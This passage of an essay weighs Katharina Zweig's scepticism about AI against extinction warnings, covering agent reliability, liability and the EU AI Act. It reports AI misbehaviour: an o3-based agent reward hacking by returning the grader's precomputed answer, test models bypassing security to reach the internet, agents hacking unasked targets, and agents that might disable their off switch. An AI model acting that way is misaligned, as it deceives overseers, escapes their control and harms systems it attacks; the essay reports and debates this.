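A machine also need not be malicious to be dangerous. At a press briefing in December 2023, published as Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the ethicist Jessica Heesen asked why a superintelligence should be malicious. According to von Wendt, it need only be indifferent to something we forgot to mention. Mannino and colleagues recall a much smaller case from 2010, in which trading programs interacted with the US stock market in a way nobody had foreseen, and some major shares lost more than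 90 percent of their value within minutes before recovering. Zweig's own work on COMPAS is about software that can harm people without understanding anything about them. Those who warn about superintelligence add that future software might also prevent people from correcting it.

One could put Zweig's tilde in front of the advocates' verbs and write that an agent ~wants to keep running and ~plans to disable its off switch. This describes the machine more carefully, but doesn't make it any easier to turn off.

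Even if the advocates are right, much of Zweig's case still holds. A machine's evaluation of an essay would still express no value judgment, and people would still be responsible for what they build and use. Bostrom, whom she names among those who warn about AI, agrees with her on responsibility. He and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should be comprehensible, predictable and hard to manipulate, and that it should be clear who is responsible if an accident happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise rejects the idea that AI development is a throw of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

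Her statement that machines have no intelligence comparable to ours is not a good reason for calm. But her claim that they cannot adapt to changing situations is about ability. If it were true, it would be a good answer to von Wendt, since a system that fails whenever circumstances change could not hold out against people trying to stop it.

Someone can also doubt the abilities of today's machines and still be alarmed about future ones. The AI researcher Holger Hoos said at the same briefing that ChatGPT could reason only to a very limited extent and that AGI was still a long way off. He nevertheless wanted to ban research aimed at AGI because he thought society was not remotely ready to handle it responsibly.

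### What machines do without human understanding

Open mathematical problems are a good test of whether a machine can do something without understanding it as we do, because a model cannot copy a solution that nobody has written down. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system in which language models write and revise programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. They tried it on more than 50 open problems. In about three quarters of cases it matched the best known solution, and in about a fifth it found a better one. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

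Such a system tries many programs and uses an automatic test to evaluate them. But there are far too many possible programs to try blindly, so it needs language models to generate promising changes.

At the 2023 briefing another AI researcher, Kristian Kersting, said that people had once treated chess as the test of machine intelligence and were now doing the same with mathematics. He did not think mathematics was the essential thing and found social norms more interesting and more difficult. He had a point, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but no program can certify that a letter to a godmother has the right tone. Success in mathematics therefore shows that machines can do very difficult intellectual work without human understanding, but it tells us less about tasks where nobody can say exactly what a correct answer is.

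Medicine is closer to the decisions that worry Zweig. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, compares their system MAI-DxO with a group of physicians on simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The system was right up to 85.5 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for the physicians. The physicians could not consult reference books or colleagues, so the gap probably overstates the system's advantage over ordinary practice.

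Choosing the next test based on the last one's result is one way to adapt to a changing situation, so these findings count against the general form of Zweig's claim. They also make her advice never to let AI predict risks look too broad. Mannino and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that statistical methods usually beat the judgment of clinical experts. But a simulated case contains only what its makers put into it, so it cannot show how the system would handle something they had not thought of, like the European phone number that Zweig's complaints bot could not process.

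Hacking is the ability that matters most for the September warnings, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident hacked real targets, regardless of how much they understood.

### Capable agents that nobody can rely on

Zweig's advice not to give an agent a credit card has better support than her explanation for it. *τ-bench* (2024), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra, tested agents with simulated shop and airline customers who wanted, for example, to change an order or a flight. An agent built on GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks on a single try, but fewer than 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight tries. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures do not describe current ones. But a customer who hands over a credit card still needs to know how reliably the agent succeeds, and a single successful booking is weak evidence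 of that.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent books a trip to Iceland in ten steps, and each step has a 97 percent chance of going right, it completes the booking without a mistake only about 74 percent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them, so an agent that checks its own work should do better. Accumulated errors still explain why a model can look almost perfect in a demonstration and disappoint a customer.

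An agent can also cheat, for example by making an unfinished task look finished. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the testing organisation METR described an agent built on OpenAI's model o3 that had to make a program run faster. The agent found the correct answer, which the grading software had already calculated, and returned it instead of doing the work. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, and in less than 1 percent of runs on another set, which was mostly software tasks.

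The differences between tasks are so large that a single verdict on whether agents are trustworthy is of little use. But customers of a travel service rarely know how the company tested its agent, so Zweig's caution is reasonable for them.

An agent that is too unreliable to book a holiday can still be dangerous. A traveller needs every booking to be right, but an attacker trying to get into a company's network can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is more than 99 percent.

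This is why such agents worry both sides. Zweig fears that people will hand decisions to a machine whose mistakes they cannot foresee and nobody will answer for. Hoos made a similar point in 2023, saying that part of the danger from AGI already existed because people credited systems with abilities the systems lacked. Amodei fears what the agents in the Hugging Face incident could have done if they had been more capable.

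Some of their remedies are similar too. Zweig would not give an agent a credit card, which limits what it can do when it goes wrong. Amodei's outside evaluators resemble the panel of experts that Krafft and Zweig want for high-risk software, although his evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Krafft and Zweig would come close to banning software in their highest risk class, and von Wendt wants developers to stop work on general AI until they know how to control it.

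In the cases Zweig studied, a court or a company could still correct a wrong decision once someone had traced it to the people responsible. But if people permanently lost control of a system, finding out who was responsible would no longer help, so they would have to inspect the system, and reject it if necessary, before anyone switched it on.

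## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics object to extinction warnings because of their effects, whether or not the danger is real. In September 2026, after people at OpenAI and Anthropic had spoken out, Schwarzwälder Bote's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) asked whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers. The objection usually combines three claims: that the warnings reduce concern about present harms, that they serve the companies that issue them, and that they shift responsibility from people to machines. Someone can accept one of these claims without the others, and the evidence for each differs.

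### What Zweig has said

Zweig's known statements do not go as far as these three claims. The closest are her remarks in the 2025 book about the human roots of the fear of AI and about Sam Altman's own goals, and her statement in Heilbronn that there is "no entity behind" the machine. She does not say in any of them that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from present harms or from the people responsible for them. The question in the title of her Saatkorn episode, about what we are currently ignoring, is the host's and concerns AI in recruiting. No statement of hers from the German debate of September and October 2026 is known.

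The claim that Zweig thinks warnings of extinction distract from present harms is therefore an inference from her emphasis on responsibility. The inference is plausible but not certain, since someone can hold people responsible for their software and still regard the fear of extinction as a harmless mistake.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Others made the charge openly. On 19 September, the Berlin newspaper *taz* published *Das Hauptproblem ist die Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Bergt, 2026), an interview with the AI researcher Theresa Züger. The headline, a quote from Züger, means "The main problem is irresponsibility". In its introduction, the newspaper adds that tech bosses who fantasise about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility, and that we need AI oriented towards the common good. The accusation about motives is in the newspaper's words, so it is safer to attribute only the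 remark about irresponsibility to Züger.

Zweig would probably agree with that diagnosis, but for a different reason. The accusation in *taz* depends on what tech bosses intend. She argues that a machine cannot bear responsibility, an argument that would hold even if they were all sincere.

Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology, was more cautious. When Bergt (2026) asked her in *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?* whether AI was as great a danger as war or the climate crisis, she found that hard to quantify. She said that AI clearly is a danger, though not in the way people usually present it, and that the public discussion is mainly about frontier models, the most capable current systems. Unlike Zweig in Heilbronn, she did not reject the fear that AI will kill us. She can think the debate has the wrong focus without having to show that the most capable models are harmless.

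The bluntest version came from the columnist Sander (2026), whose *Ja, KI wird uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst* ran under the label "Anthropic's diversionary tactic". Sander called the claim that AI could wipe out humanity ridiculous, on the grounds that the threat is much more immediate. The column combines a claim about companies' motives with a claim about how likely extinction is, and the first does not support the second.

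### Do the warnings crowd out other worries?

The idea is older than the autumn debate. O'Shaughnessy (2023) was already concerned about the effect on policy in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that focusing on extinction in the distant future may prevent us from addressing the dangers AI poses to society today. The Berlin research institute HIIG also objected that a *Spiegel* cover story portraying AI as a potential "killing machine" had lumped together many distinct AI systems, and asked which debates remained invisible as a result.

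All of them assume that attention is limited, so that more attention to extinction leaves less for present harms such as biased credit scores. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether this is true of public concern in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance so that they could not pick a flattering result afterwards. Some participants saw news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All participants then rated how much various risks of AI worried them.

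Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but their concern about immediate harms stayed about as high as before. If the warnings had distracted them, that concern should have fallen. People in all groups were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random and had a large sample, so this is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim. But reading a few headlines in a survey is much less exposure than weeks of coverage like that of September 2026, when *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* (Stoppel, 2026) took readers of a large news site through a thought experiment about how a superintelligence could kill everyone. A more basic problem is that attitudes cannot show how politicians spend their time or funders their money. People can worry about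 two things at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends four of its ten days of hearings on loss of control has six left for everything else, and research grants are limited in the same way.

There is less evidence about institutions, and it is mixed. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 civil society groups and others complained in an open letter that the summit marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the harms that Zweig studies. But the institute's new priorities included fraud and child sexual abuse alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so the government's interest in security and crime explains the change at least as well as fear of extinction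 does.

Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026) reports that Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, responded to the doomsday scenarios by proposing an inspection body for US technology companies and telling their bosses to open up the black box. Zweig's laboratory might have made the same demand. An inspector with access to a company's models could look for discrimination as well as for signs that a model evades control.

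The warnings probably don't reduce public concern about present harms, at least for the people and headlines that Hoes and Gilardi studied. Whether they displace laws and research on those harms is unsettled. A study would have to compare what parliaments debated and funders paid for before and after the warnings became prominent. It would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which appeared a few months before the first big wave of warnings.

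### Do the warnings serve the companies?

The German columnist Sascha Lobo made this accusation years before *taz* did. As Heil summarises in his interview with Karl von Wendt, Lobo warned that AI companies have every interest in focusing on speculative future risks to distract from present ones. Companies could gain in at least two other ways. The claim that a product might end the world can make it seem worth investing in, and safety rules that only rich companies can afford would keep smaller competitors out.

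At least one company has done roughly what Lobo described, warning about future machines while resisting rules for the ones it sells. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The following month *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under Europe's planned AI law.

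Von Wendt accepts part of this. He told Heil that he understands why people distrust Altman and Musk, who may be motivated by commercial interest or self-importance and are doing everything to bring about the risks they describe. But more than 200 well-known scientists also signed the 2023 statement, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Lobo has called such people "useful idiots", which von Wendt finds arrogant. He would rather discuss the arguments than anyone's motives.

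He is right that a motive cannot refute an argument, but it does affect how much one should trust the speaker. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check what its chief scientist says about unreleased models, so the company's interests matter when judging those claims. They matter much less for the argument about instrumental goals, which anyone can examine. Jacob Coxon's warning is hard to explain as marketing, since he gave up his job at Anthropic to issue it.

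Some critics of extinction warnings also have commercial interests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who warns that talk of extinction may keep us from addressing present dangers, is a vice president at Google. Such interests are not a reason to dismiss his argument or Hinton's.

### Who answers for what an agent does unasked

The claim that extinction warnings shift responsibility has some truth to it. The subject of the sentence "AI could kill all humans" is a machine, and a listener may forget that someone has to build it first. Companies do sometimes try to shift responsibility to their software. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Before a Canadian tribunal, it argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity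 responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

Zweig's remark that there is "no entity behind" the machine rebuts Air Canada's defence, because if the chatbot cannot be held responsible, the airline must be. But this defence had nothing to do with superintelligence. It is the old excuse of appealing to "the algorithm", which Goldman Sachs employees made about the Apple credit card, and a company can make it about even the most ordinary software.

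Agents make her principle harder to apply. At an August 2026 press briefing, published as Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), the moderator mentioned models that had bypassed security measures and gained internet access unnoticed to solve test tasks. Some of their developers seemed surprised by what the models could do. Nassehi writes in *KI 007*, an issue of the German magazine *Kursbuch*, that the question of who is accountable for AI agents' acts recurs throughout the issue. In the COMPAS case, Zweig's chain of responsibilities includes a person who chose the data and a judge who used the score, but when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody mentioned to it, no person in the chain chose that step.

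The chain still helps, because people made other choices that allowed it. The developer trained the model and decided it was ready for release. The operator gave the agent access to the internet, and the user set the task. Similarly, a dog owner is often liable for a bite they neither ordered nor wanted. Zweig's principle does not settle how to divide the blame among several people, or whether anyone is at fault if all of them took reasonable care.

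The people who warn of extinction mostly want developers to be held liable for harm. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause also demanded liability for harm caused by AI. Von Wendt cites another appeal from that year, by Bengio, Hinton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others, asking governments to hold developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent. These demands contradict the idea that the warnings as such are meant to help companies avoid responsibility.

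The word "foresee" could still allow a company to escape responsibility if it can argue that nobody expected its agent's behaviour. The warnings make this argument less credible. A developer who has warned that agents may attack systems nobody asked them to attack would struggle to convince a court that such an attack was unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular target.

European law has moved partly towards strict liability, under which the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective agent deletes a customer's family photos, the manufacturer may have to pay. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, such as those from an agent booking the wrong week in Iceland. The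 manufacturer can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given existing scientific knowledge. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on liability for AI that would have made it easier to sue over other kinds of harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

### One law for both kinds of harm

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, is meant to address both extinction risk and present harms by regulating different things, which suggests that the two concerns need not be rivals. Most of the Act concerns what people use a system for. It bans social scoring, which Krafft and Zweig had put in their highest risk class, and predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. It classes software for recruitment, credit scoring and grading students as high-risk. Whoever uses such a system has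 to assign competent people to oversee it, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's part in it. Zweig is stricter than the Act about schools and advises against having AI evaluate essays at all.

A separate part concerns general-purpose models, whatever people later do with them. Developers of the most powerful ones have to test them, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents. Von Wendt told Heil he was glad that Germany had apparently failed in its attempt to exempt such models. A code of practice from July 2025 spells out the duties. It names four risks that developers must always examine:

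- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does.

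On paper, one law can address both kinds of harm, and its two parts share tools such as testing and incident reports. But their timing has differed. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit were also due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027.

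Warnings of extinction do not seem to have caused the delay, although a critic could call it proof of distraction because the rules closest to Zweig's work are the ones that were postponed. The Commission pointed to technical standards that were not ready and to the burden on companies, and industry had lobbied for more time. People who want protection from biased software have to wait because of an argument about costs, and companies use the same argument against strict rules for their most powerful models.

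Von Wendt has more fundamental doubts about the other half of the law. He told Heil that we do not even begin to understand how systems like GPT-4 work, and that beyond some level of ability nobody will be able to predict whether a general AI could become uncontrollable. If he is right, a developer could pass every test the code requires and still release a dangerous model. Software that sorts job applicants is easier to check, because an inspector can submit the same application under a man's name and a woman's and compare the results.
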